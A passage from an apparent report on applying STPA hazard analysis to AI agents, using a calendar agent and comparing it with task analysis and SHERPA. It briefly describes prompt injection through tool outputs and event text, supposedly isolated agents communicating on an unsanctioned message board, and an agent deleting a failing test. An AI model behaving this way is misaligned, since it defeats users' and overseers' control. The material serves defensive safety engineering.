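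Part of Prudentia's gain comes from better questions to the user. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but gives the email's author a good deal of authority, so the user should read all ten items before vouching for it.

No real users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that failed a check in successful runs and assumed a person would have approved them. They acknowledge that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. The calendar agent leaked the appointment without any attacker, and a deployer may still want a person to watch for such mistakes.

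Hong and colleagues found no such trade-off between safety and usefulness. Enforcing the rules in software maintained or improved task completion on their three benchmarks. They suggest that a refused tool call clearly signals the agent to try something else, when it might otherwise have finished with a wrong result. Their results probably differ from those of Fides because most of their rules were simple checks on a tool call, such as refusing to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken. A check like this blocks one bad call, while a label can restrict everything the agent does after reading one untrusted email.

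### Which constraints software can enforce

A program can check some constraints using only the tool call and a record of earlier calls. Ray gives two examples, a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. A program can enforce both exactly if it has a reliable clock and log. The calendar agent's constraint, "email only the attendees of the meeting that moved", is nearly as simple to enforce because the program can look up the attendees.

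Other constraints need labels that somebody has to supply and keep correct. The calendar can derive some of these automatically, for instance by treating an event's attendees as its permitted readers. This rule will sometimes be wrong, and the program would enforce it anyway. It would hide an appointment from the user's assistant, who may need to know about it without attending, and show it to an attendee invited by mistake.

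The hardest constraints to enforce are those that depend on what a text means. To enforce "No email may contain personal information," a program has to judge whether "he's at the clinic again" counts. Deployers often give this job to a second language model, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 20 of 10,000 emails contain personal information, and the checker catches 95 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It stops 19 leaks, misses one, and holds up 499 harmless emails. Making the checker less strict would free some of those emails but let more leaks through.

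Ray shows that this trade-off has a hard limit for a single decision. For any rate of missed violations, there is a lowest possible rate of false alarms, and only better information can lower it, because combining checkers that use the same information doesn't help. A deployer also can't reliably predict the trade-off by testing the checker on old logs, because an agent that meets a refusal will try something else, and those new attempts aren't in the logs.

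It is often better to redesign the action so that the check no longer depends on meaning. If there is a separate action for announcing that an event has moved, a program can fill in the title and times from the calendar, and nobody has to judge the wording. The agent can no longer explain the change, which is an advantage in this case.

Hong and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 74 percent of the requirements in their three benchmarks, and that 95 percent of those needed only simple checks. Simple checks would therefore cover about 70 percent of all the requirements. This is encouraging, but the three benchmarks have unusually clear rules. The same study reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85 percent had no verifiable requirements. They either had no rules or set goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term. The rest were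 all for agents with a specific job, such as handling airline bookings.

An enforceable constraint has no effect until someone implements it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a machine-readable map that links each constraint on an AI hazard-analysis tool to the file and piece of code that enforces it. A deployer could use a similar map to find constraints that no code enforces, but would still need to test whether the existing code works.

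### Safeguards can act unsafely too

A program that blocks tool calls is itself a controller, so it can block at the wrong time or fail to block at all. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use a version of STPA that checks for such failures. They first design safeguards for the hazards they have found, then add the safeguards to the control structure and examine how the safeguards' own control actions could go wrong. One of their examples is a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers.

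The main example in one position paper is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. One hazard was that nobody could monitor the chatbot's performance, so the paper adds a dashboard. Analysing the dashboard as part of the control structure showed that nothing ensured an operator would look at it regularly, spot problems, or keep paying attention after too many notifications. The paper therefore adds automatic alerts, a process for tracking down and removing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. The example is only an illustration, and nobody has measured whether these additions would make the chatbot safer.

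Applied to the program that guards the calendar agent's email, the same analysis gives:

| Type | Unsafe action by the safeguard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | It doesn't block an email that contains private details | Leak |
| Given | It blocks a harmless notice that Bob needs | Stale time |
| Mistimed | It asks the user for approval after Bob has set out | Stale time |
| Wrong duration | It keeps holding a notice after the user has approved it | Stale time |

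Three of the four leave Bob with the wrong time, and a deployer who tested the safeguard only for leaks would miss all three. The remedies are mostly simple. For example, if the user doesn't answer within ten minutes, the safeguard could send Bob a notice of the new time without the disputed sentence.

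## Authority shared among people and several agents

The calendar agent shares control of its email with the safeguard that can block that email. People and other agents can also share control of a process. Whether one controller's action is safe may then depend on what the other does, so two agents can together cause a hazard even if the deployer has set sensible limits for each.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* draws on Leplat's view that accidents are most likely in overlap areas, where controllers act on the same process, and boundary areas, where their separate processes meet. Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of joint activity, although these were a small share of all activity areas. Such areas may be busier or more dangerous for other reasons, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of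 shared control.

### Conflicts, gaps and handovers

Two controllers conflict when their actions don't work together, even if each action would have been fine alone. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave contradictory advice. One pilot followed the system and the other followed the controller. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the aircraft would not have collided if both pilots had followed the system or both had followed the controller.

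Conflicts between software agents can be harder to notice, because a calendar may accept both changes and keep the later one. Leveson and Thomas list a wrong priority scheme among the reasons a process can respond badly to competing commands. Keeping the later change is a priority scheme, though probably nobody chose it with safety in mind.

A gap arises when each controller assumes that the other will act. At an iron and steel plant that Leplat describes, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it. On an A320 approaching Bangalore, the pilot disconnected his flight director and assumed that his copilot would do the same. The copilot left his on, which put the aircraft into a different descent mode from the recommended one and contributed to a crash short of the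 runway.

In a bad handover, a person receives authority before they know enough to use it safely. One factor in the loss of contact with the SOHO spacecraft in 1998 was that nobody had told its operators about a change to the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. They had the authority to run the procedure but no longer knew what it did. The calendar agent's user could cause a similar problem by going on leave and asking an assistant to supervise the agent. If the user has treatment every Thursday and has told only the agent's previous session, the assistant may approve a meeting for Thursday. The user should therefore keep the authority until the assistant has confirmed the open requests and the times to avoid, and someone must hold it throughout the handover.

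### Sharing, delegating and advising

Two controllers share authority when either can give the same control action without asking the other. This is sometimes desirable, as in Leveson and Thomas's example of several operators who can each abort an operation as soon as they see an unsafe condition, without going through a chain of command. For the same reason, the calendar agent's user and deployer should both be able to switch it off. Authority to move meetings is less suitable for sharing, because a second order to move a meeting can do harm, while a second stop order does not.

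Delegation is different because the controller that hands over an action still supervises it and can take it back. For example, pilots normally leave braking to automation, but in an emergency they may be able to bypass it and brake directly. Direct access to the calendar gives a user a similar bypass, which they lack if they can cancel the agent's changes only by asking the agent.

Advice carries no authority, since the recipient is free to ignore it. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses where advice ends and control begins in nuclear power plants. An AI system that helps control-room operators diagnose a fault is advisory, while one that bypasses the control room and acts on the plant is a controller. As with the hospital's sepsis alert, the same software can be either. Using a language model to search old incident reports raises little regulatory concern, but Bye argues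 that regulators should treat the model as part of the control loop once it gives operators live advice.

People may treat a message as an order even when it is called advice. In the 2002 collision, both sources issued advisories, and each pilot obeyed one of them. When a person or an agent receives advice from two sources, the deployer has to decide in advance which takes priority.

### Extending STPA to coordination

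Basic STPA can record all these problems. An analyst can include the other controller's behaviour in the context of an unsafe control action, and the handbook tells analysts to consider what each controller believes about the others. But the method has no step for working through the combinations, so an analyst has to think of them unaided. Two lines of research that began at MIT add such steps.

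*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) introduced STPA-Coordination, which adds steps for asking how coordination between decision-makers could lead to unsafe control. The analyst uses four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, to guide the search. Johnson applied the method to the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and reported hazardous coordination scenarios and recommendations that were not in the official functional hazard analysis. Because that was a different kind of analysis, the comparison doesn't show how many of those scenarios basic STPA would have found.

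Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, used the method on a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. They emphasise that coordination differs from communication, since two agents can exchange many messages and still take conflicting actions. The presentation mainly explains how to build the analysis in a systems-engineering modelling language, which took 54 hours. It doesn't test whether the added steps find more than basic STPA does.

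The group's later journal article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), is one of the foundations of a drone swarm study by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In that study, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day certification course in which operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles, one covering the mission and the other the vehicles. They followed STPA's usual four steps but looked for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements.

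They found that operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from a peer, particularly while switching roles, and this delayed some tasks. Alerts sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed cues. Operators were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task. The proposed remedies include an interface that shows who has command authority.

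These findings are useful to anyone who supervises several agents, but they are weak evidence for the method. The researchers chose STPA-Coordination because observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course. The detailed analysis covers only one session, and no other team analysed it with basic STPA.

The second line of research starts from a description of how controllers work together. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, identify nine dynamics:

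- controllers coordinate sideways, close control loops for one another and align their beliefs
- they share authority, transfer it or change who holds which part of it
- the hierarchy, the members of the team or the connections between them change during operation

In a sample of 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, designs not yet in service had more of these dynamics than systems already in use, though the sample wasn't representative.

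Kopeikin developed this into a method called STPA-Teaming. The analyst first adds the nine dynamics to the control structure, then lists unsafe combinations of control actions. With two controllers that can each give two actions, every action is either given or withheld, which makes 16 combinations. For *n* controllers with *m* actions each, the number is

N = 2^(n × m)

Three agents with four actions each would have 4,096 combinations. A second list covers order, such as one controller ending its action before the other starts a different one. Nobody could review a list this long by hand, so Kopeikin wrote an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

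Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe combination could occur, looking first at the controllers' internal decisions, then at the nine dynamics, and then at other causes such as faulty feedback. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working as a team and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. As with Thomas's evaluations of his scenario classes, some of these may have been found simply because the system was analyzed a second time. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, later used both STPA and STPA-Teaming on laser links between aircraft. The combined analysis found that poor coordination, as well as component failures, could cause the link to be lost.

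### Adding an agent that books rooms

Suppose the deployer of the calendar agent adds a room agent, which reserves and releases meeting rooms. If it can't find a room, it may move the meeting and tell the attendees. Both agents read the same calendar but don't message each other. The analysis needs one new hazard, "no room", which means that a meeting has no room when it takes place.

Bob's meeting and a budget meeting are both at noon, and both need the user and the same room. Each agent notices the clash, sees that three o'clock is free, and can resolve it by moving one meeting.

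| Does the calendar agent move Bob's meeting to three? | Does the room agent move the budget meeting to three? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Double booking at noon |
| Yes | No | Safe |
| No | Yes | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Double booking at three |

Neither agent can tell whether its own move is safe without knowing what the other will do. Requiring each agent to resolve any clash it finds leads to the outcome in the last row, while letting each leave the clash to the other allows the outcome in the first row. The deployer therefore has to give the decision to one of them.

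The table below lists this pair of failures and four others. In every row, each agent's behaviour would be safe if the other agent behaved differently.

| What the two agents do | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each moves one of the clashing meetings to the same time | Double booking | Only the calendar agent may change a meeting's time, though the room agent may propose one |
| Each leaves the clash for the other | Double booking | The calendar agent must resolve every clash, including those the room agent reports |
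| The calendar agent moves a meeting, and the room agent leaves the existing booking alone | No room | The room agent must find a room for every new time, whoever chose it |
| The room agent releases the noon room for a meeting that is about to move, and the calendar agent drops the move because the user objects | No room | The room agent must keep the old room until the calendar has saved the new time |
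| The calendar agent announces three o'clock while the room agent gives the last free room to another meeting | No room | The calendar agent must not announce a time until the room agent is holding a room for it |
| The calendar agent writes the reason for a move in the user's private notes, and the room agent copies the notes to the screen outside the room | Leak | The room agent may display only that the room is taken and until when |

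The first constraint removes some of the room agent's authority. The others mostly set the order of actions, and the deployer has to check that all the constraints can be met together. If the calendar agent waits for a room before it changes the time, while the room agent waits for the new time before it looks for a room, neither will act. Changing the time first avoids this deadlock, but if no room is free, the calendar shows three o'clock while the attendees still expect noon.

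A workable order is to hold a room at three, change the time, announce it, and then release the noon room. The calendar agent must therefore be able to request a hold from the room agent, which adds an arrow to the control structure. Each hold also needs an expiry time, or an abandoned move will block a room all afternoon.

The deployer could instead merge the two agents. This would remove the risk that each leaves the work to the other, but the merged agent would have the authority of both, and it could still do the steps in the wrong order.

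### Approval is also a control action

Asking a person to confirm an action adds another controller, and that person's approval can be unsafe in the same four ways as any other control action. If the user never answers a request to move Bob's meeting, the clash remains. If the user answers after Bob has set out, the approval is too late. Permission to "move anything you need to today" can stay in force after the user's plans have changed. The user can also approve a move to three o'clock without knowing that no room is free.

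Kopeikin and colleagues give an example of late approval from *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and Leveson, 2021). Software that controls a fleet of drones proposes a course of action, and the operator approves it after it has stopped meeting the mission's objectives. The software may cause this by revising its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. Telling the operator to work faster would not fix this.

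The calendar agent's user could face the same problem. If the agent revises its proposal every five minutes as room availability changes, and the user takes eight minutes to answer, every approval will be for an outdated proposal. The agent should stop revising the proposal while the user considers it, and the room agent should hold the room for longer than eight minutes. Because other things can change in the meantime, a program should check that the time is still free before it carries out the move.

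The quality of an approval also depends on the feedback the approver receives. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight, and whether people who have only monitored a system for a long time will still be able to intervene. He poses these as research questions and reports no experiments on them. He also suggests what he calls a wild idea, having a language model mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. A deployer could similarly test users with an occasional bad proposal, but would have to ensure that approving it has no effect.

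Adding a second approver may not help much. After the loss of a Milstar satellite, investigators learned that nobody had tested the launch vehicle's software with the actual flight data tape, because each group involved in testing had assumed another group was doing so. If both the user and an assistant have to approve a message, the deployer should tell each of them what to check. For instance, the user could check for private details and the assistant could check the recipients.

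### Links missing from the diagram

An analyst can list unsafe combinations only for controllers known to affect one another, so the analysis assumes that the control structure shows every link between them. That assumption can fail even in the small example, because the agents can exchange information without a message channel. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish active exchange, through messages, from passive exchange, in which one controller observes another. The room agent observes the calendar agent whenever it reads an event that the calendar agent has changed. If the room agent treats text in the event's description as an instruction, the calendar agent can direct it through a link that the control structure does not show.

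Bye raises the same concern about nuclear plants, where an AI system that seems separate from the control loop may have hidden links to it, and asks what criteria would show that a system is confined. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

To look for missing links, a deployer can list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including calendars, shared files, inboxes and logs. Each place needs either an arrow on the diagram or a block in the software. The list could be very long for agents that can run shell commands, so it is safer to block all connections between them by default and open only those on the diagram. The deployer should then test the blocks by trying to pass a message from one agent to another.

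## Does a control structure set sharper limits than a task breakdown?

STPA takes more work than listing an agent's subtasks and deciding which ones it may do alone. That work is easier to justify if the resulting limits are sharper. But a limit can be sharp in one respect and blunt in another. "The agent must never send email" is easy to enforce, for example, but it stops every harmless notice. Five questions separate the things "sharper" could mean:

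- Can a person or program tell, at the moment of action, whether the limit permits the action?
- Does the limit cover actions that the agent omits or mistimes?
- Does it also apply to the people who supervise the agent?
- Can a reader trace it back to a loss?
- Does it leave harmless actions alone?

### Goals, subtasks and plans

John Annett and colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, originally to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) gives each subtask four parts: a goal, the circumstances that make the goal active, the action that achieves it, and the feedback that shows it has been achieved. A plan then specifies when to do each subtask. The plan can be a fixed sequence, a choice between subtasks depending on the situation, or several subtasks done at once.

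One of Annett's examples is the work of a supermarket cashier. Under the top-level plan, the cashier sets up the till at the start of the shift, serves customers as they arrive, and closes the till at the end. If something spills, the cashier cleans the conveyor. The cashier refers any problem they can't deal with to a supervisor. This last step limits the cashier's authority, but according to a note beside it, supervisors are not always at their desks.

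Analysts could go on dividing subtasks forever, so they need a rule for stopping. Annett's rule is to stop when

p × c

is acceptably low, where p is the probability that the subtask fails and c is the cost if it does. Suppose the calendar agent names the wrong room in one notice out of 50, and each mistake costs somebody five minutes. The expected cost is 0.1 minutes per notice, so the analyst can probably leave that subtask alone.

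Annett points out that the method doesn't include a list of possible errors. SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which David Embrey published in 1986, adds one. According to HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre's review of human-factors methods, the analyst classes each subtask at the lowest level of the breakdown as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has its own possible errors, 24 across all five, and the analyst decides which are credible. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequences, whether a later step could correct it, how likely it is, whether it is critical, and what might prevent it.

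Many of these errors resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

| STPA type | Similar errors in SHERPA |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Operation omitted, information not communicated |
| Given | Wrong operation on right object, right operation on wrong object, operation too little or too much |
| Mistimed | Operation mistimed |
| Wrong duration | Operation too long or too short, operation incomplete |

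SHERPA also covers faulty checks and missing information at this stage. STPA mostly covers them in its fourth step, because a task such as reading a calendar isn't a control action.

### The calendar agent's work, divided into subtasks

Annett notes that a subtask can belong to a person or a machine. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, lists this kind of allocation among the method's established uses. A deployer could therefore set the calendar agent's authority with a breakdown like the one below, whose overall goal is a calendar without clashes.

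| Subtask | When the plan calls for it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for clashes | After each edit to the calendar | Agent |
| 2. Propose a meeting to move and a new time | If there is a clash | Agent |
| 3. Accept or reject the proposal | When the agent makes one | User |
| 4. Change the meeting's time | If the user accepts | Agent |
| 5. Tell each attendee the new time | When the calendar has saved the change | Agent |
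| 6. Settle the clash by hand | If the user rejects every proposal | User |

The next table compares three ways of setting limits. The first uses only the names of the subtasks and who does each one, and forbids the agent to do anything else. The second adds the plans and a SHERPA analysis. The third uses the control structure and the unsafe control actions.

| Problem | Subtask names only | Plans and SHERPA | Control structure |
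|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves a meeting after attendees have set out | Allowed | Covered by "operation mistimed" | Covered as a mistimed action |
| The agent doesn't tell Bob about the move | Not covered, because the agent may send notices but doesn't have to | Covered by "information not communicated" | Covered as a withheld action |
| The email to Bob reveals the medical appointment | Allowed | Covered if the analyst thinks of privacy | Covered by the leak hazard |
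| The agent puts the reason for the move in the event's description | Forbidden, because no subtask includes it | Forbidden for the same reason | Covered if the analyst lists this action separately |
| The user accepts a proposal too late | Not covered | Covered by "check mistimed" | Covered if the analyst includes the user's actions |
| The deployer leaves the agent's access in place after retiring it | Not covered | Not covered, because this is outside the task | Covered by the deployer's control actions |

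The control structure sets much sharper limits than the subtask names, but only slightly sharper ones than the full task analysis. The differences are clearest for the leaked appointment and the deployer.

An analyst using SHERPA looks for ways a subtask can go wrong, but the email to Bob achieves the goal of subtask 5 because he learns the new time. The analyst could stretch the error type "wrong information communicated" to cover the email, or write a better goal. Annett allows a goal to have several criteria, such as reaching a destination with little effort and no injury. The goal here could be that every attendee knows the new time and nobody learns anything private. The method can therefore cover privacy, but only if somebody thinks of it. STPA makes this more likely because analysts start by asking stakeholders what they value.

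A task breakdown has the advantage of forbidding every action that isn't on its list, including actions whose dangers nobody has thought of. A list of unsafe control actions forbids only the ones the analyst has found, so a deployer who allows everything else is relying on the analyst to have missed nothing.

### The argument for STPA

The case for STPA's limits has three premises and a conclusion:

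1. Whether an action is hazardous depends on its context.
2. The name of a task doesn't include that context.
3. An unsafe control action does include it.
4. Limits based on unsafe control actions are therefore sharper than limits based on the names of tasks.

The first premise is nearly always true. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. This was sensible on land, but the area relies on car ferries, where every parked car moves with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) makes the same point about deleting email, which may be right or wrong depending on the email's contents, whether the account is personal or for work, and whether the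 goal is to clear out junk or destroy sensitive messages.

Some actions, however, are hazardous in every situation a particular agent will meet, such as erasing a company's only backups. For these, a flat ban is as sharp as a limit that depends on context, and simpler. Engineers wouldn't deliberately design such an action into a system, but an agent that can run shell commands can do it, along with thousands of other things.

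The second premise is true of task names but not of task plans. The name "Change the meeting's time" doesn't specify when the agent may do so, but the plan requires the user to accept first. Software can enforce conditions like this. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that translates a written manual into logical rules and checks each tool call against them. The rules cover whether the call is safe, advances the procedure and has correct arguments, and the agent gets advice when a call fails. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a rule language with terms such as "before" and "after". A rule in this language can stop an agent from using a tool until the agent has called the one that checks the user's identity.

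However, a plan mostly specifies when a subtask is due, which may not be when it is safe. The plan for subtask 5 has to specify that the calendar has saved the change, because otherwise there is nothing to announce, but it would work without specifying what Bob is entitled to know. HFIDTC reports a related criticism of SHERPA and similar methods, that they take little account of the equipment and surroundings a person works with.

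The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide to choosing safety methods in healthcare, describes an autonomous infusion pump that can request authority to work outside clinical guidelines. The guide says SHERPA is suited to errors like labelling the wrong syringe, but less suited to a case in which a software update elsewhere in the hospital cancels the pump's request. In that case, no person carrying out a subtask has made a mistake, but the pump's authority is no longer what the staff expect. An STPA analyst could include the hospital's software in the control structure and ask what happens when the request disappears. The guide compares the ideas behind the methods and doesn't report a trial, so the example illustrates SHERPA's scope but doesn't measure it.

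Whether the third premise holds depends on the analyst. An unsafe control action is supposed to include a context, but analysts sometimes leave it out or only restate the problem, as in earlier examples such as "braking too long or too short."

A clear context can also be impossible to check. The control structure analysis forbids the calendar agent to move a meeting once attendees have set out, but none of the agent's tools shows where people are. The plan requires that the user has accepted, which a program can easily check, so in this case the plan's limit is easier to apply at the moment of action.

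A control structure therefore sets sharper limits than a bare list of subtasks, but the case for it over a complete task analysis is much weaker. SHERPA covers omission and timing about as well as STPA. It can also cover supervisors if the analyst counts their work as part of the task. Annett's analysis of an anti-submarine team on a warship, for example, includes the officer who directs the others. STPA is more likely to include supervisors because the control structure has a place for everyone who can direct the agent.

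Both methods connect a limit to harm. An analyst using SHERPA starts with an error and works out its consequences, while one using STPA starts with losses and hazards and works back to the actions that could cause them. If an agent causes harm while following its plan correctly, the SHERPA analyst may have no error to start from.

SHERPA also includes a rating of how likely each error is, which can help a deployer decide what to fix first. But an error that has never been known to happen is rated "low". A new agent has no history, so a deployer who followed this rule strictly would rate nearly all of its errors "low", and the ratings would become useful only after the agent had been making mistakes for a while.

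### Limits that already depend on the task

A more serious objection is that STPA may need a task breakdown to set limits. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, count shell commands beyond the coding agent's task as unsafe and limit its permissions to what the task needs. Applying either limit requires knowing what the task includes, and the usual way to find out is to break it down.

Nine of the 22 unsafe control actions in the analysis mention the task in their context, including five of the six that the agent itself can commit. The exception is writing code that contains vulnerabilities or other harmful content.

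*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that the smallest set of permissions an agent needs is "only known once the task is specified". The task is also part of the context in Tsai and Bagdasarian's email example, since whether a deletion is appropriate depends partly on its purpose. STPA can't replace a description of the task if a control action's context includes the task.

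Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. The agent could correct the login code, upgrade a library that other programs use, or delete the test. The engineer probably wants the first, might accept the second and would object to the third. An instruction to stay within the task doesn't settle which of these the agent may do, but a written task breakdown would, for example by limiting the agent's changes to the login code and requiring it to ask before it touches shared libraries.

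An STPA analyst can avoid some of this dependence by describing the state of the world instead of the task. "The agent deletes data that has no backup" and "the agent sends customer records outside the company" are hazardous during nearly any task. The calendar agent's leak is similar, because Bob isn't entitled to know about the medical appointment, whatever the agent's task is.

This works less well for broad tools. An agent that publishes the company's website has to send files outside the company, so the analyst can't treat every such transfer as a hazard. The analyst must instead specify which files may go where, and that depends on the job. The circularity is therefore severe for an agent that can run any command, though mild for one with three narrow tools.

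A task analysis has the opposite problem. Annett's rule for when to stop breaking down a task depends on how serious a failure would be, which an analyst can't estimate without knowing which outcomes matter to people. SHERPA likewise requires a definition of a serious incident before an analyst can mark an error as critical. Both methods therefore need an account of what the agent is for and an account of what must not happen. A task breakdown is a good way to produce the first, and STPA's list of losses and hazards the second.

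### Agents with no fixed task

Nobody can list in advance all the tasks of a general-purpose assistant, which might book a flight and then pay an invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that users often give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to fill in the rest as it works. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that people who give vague instructions also give the agent considerable authority over how it does the job.

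STPA is also hard to apply to these agents, which is why Doshi and colleagues deal only with agents that have a specific job. A deployer can still list the processes the agent controls, such as the user's mail, calendar and bank account, and state some hazards for each. But private information from one can leak through another, so the deployer also has to consider combinations, and the number of pairs grows from three with three applications to 435 with 30.

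*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes writing rules in advance for each application that specify which functions an agent may use for which intentions. Developers can write these rules, or a language model can generate them from the application's code or documentation. Each function call must then be checked against these rules before it runs. This replaces an endless list of tasks with a finite list of functions, and developers can review the rules before anyone relies on them.

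Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe another approach, a system that writes the limits for each request when it arrives. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but nothing that an attacker could have planted, and then writes a policy that states which sequences of tool calls are allowed. A separate program checks each call against the policy. If a call violates the policy, the agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

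If a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to look up recent transactions first. The agent can then send money only to someone who paid the user that week, and only in the amount that person paid. A list of allowed tools would let it send any amount to anyone. If the user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the system leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

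Tiffany and colleagues tested whether the policies would still block attacks if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of allowed tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

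These results are good evidence that context makes limits sharper, which is part of the argument for STPA. But the context came from the user's request and the output of earlier tool calls. Nobody carried out a hazard analysis, so the results don't show that a control structure is the best place to find that context.

The system also has gaps that a hazard analysis could help fill. It blocks unauthorised calls but does nothing if the agent leaves out a necessary one, such as a notice to Bob. A vague request produces a loose policy. Tiffany and colleagues say that the request alone can't determine whether a person should confirm an action. This depends on whether the action can be undone and how much risk the user accepts.

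Those two considerations stay much the same from one request to the next. A deployer could decide once that any payment above a certain amount needs confirmation, because losing the money counts as a loss whatever the task. Tomašev and colleagues also list reversibility as one of the task characteristics that matter for delegation. A general-purpose agent could therefore have a short list of permanent limits from STPA, plus narrower limits for each request.

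*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model to predict security policies, because the model can make unpredictable mistakes. Keeping planted text away from the model removes one source of error, but the model can still misunderstand a legitimate request. Permanent limits are also useful here because they apply even when the policy for a particular request is wrong.

### Using both methods

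Researchers have combined a control structure with an analysis of people's tasks, though not to limit an AI agent. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, wanted to list the subtasks in which people could make serious mistakes after a nuclear site with six reactors loses power. Their case study was delivering and running a portable diesel generator, which involves control rooms, support centres, an off-site emergency office and workers called in from elsewhere.

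They drew a control structure for these groups and used the unsafe control actions to find the subtasks. Standard STPA gave 38 unsafe control actions. They then adapted the types of unsafe control action to their purpose, including by merging "not given" and "given too late", which reduced the number to 25. The study shows that a control structure can help find subtasks that cross organisational boundaries, which a breakdown of one team's work might miss.

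However, a deployer shouldn't copy their changes to the method. They dropped the type of unsafe control action in which taking an action causes a hazard, because most of the danger in their case came from people acting too late or not at all. That type is one of the most important for an agent that can delete files or send private messages.

For an AI agent, it probably makes sense to work in this order:

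1. List the losses and hazards, so that later steps have something to aim at.
2. Break down the task to find out which actions the agent needs, and withhold all others.
3. Draw the control structure, including the user, the deployer and any other agents.
4. Find the contexts in which each remaining action is unsafe to give or withhold.
5. Use SHERPA's questions about checking and retrieving information on the steps where the agent only reads.

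The fifth step is useful because STPA's table of unsafe control actions does not cover cases where the agent only reads information. The error "check omitted" would prompt the analyst to require the calendar agent to reread the calendar just before it moves a meeting.

For the calendar agent, the combined limits on moving a meeting might look like this:

| Limit | Main source | Can a program check it? |
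|---|---|---|
| The agent may change only the time of a meeting that is part of a clash | Task breakdown | Yes, from the calendar and the tool call |
| The user must accept the new time first | Plan | Yes, from a record of the user's answer |
| The agent must read the calendar again just before the change | SHERPA | Yes, from the record of tool calls |
| Everyone the meeting needs must be free | Unsafe control action | Only if their calendars are visible and up to date |
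| Nobody may have set out for the old time | Unsafe control action | No, but a time limit can stand in for it |
| Every attendee must get a notice with only the title and the old and new times | Unsafe control actions | Yes, if one tool moves the meeting and sends the notices |
| The deployer must withdraw the agent's access when it is no longer in use | Control structure | Yes, if the access expires unless the deployer renews it |

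Choosing the time limit takes some judgement. If the deployer forbids changes in the last two hours before a meeting, most attendees won't have left when the ban begins, but someone with a three-hour train journey will have. The ban would also stop the agent from moving online meetings, which nobody has to travel to. The deployer could exempt online meetings and set a longer limit for those with attendees from other cities, as long as the calendar records where each meeting takes place and where people are coming from.

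## What studies comparing hazard analysis methods have found

The case for STPA over a task breakdown has so far relied on reasoning about one calendar agent. Researchers have also compared STPA and its relatives with other methods by applying them to the same system. The systems studied include a cycling team, train doors and a self-driving car, but no tool-calling AI agent, and none of the comparisons includes SHERPA. The methods closest to SHERPA that they tested are two that analyse tasks as part of a wider model.

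### Methods built partly on tasks

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL) represents a system as three networks, which show its agents (people, machines and organisations), its tasks, and the information they use. The analyst breaks each link between agents or between tasks by asking what would happen if information stopped passing along it. Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, demonstrated the method on Royal Navy training in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile attacking a frigate. Their networks had seven agents joined by 19 links and ten tasks joined by 12. They identified 137 risks by breaking these 31 links.

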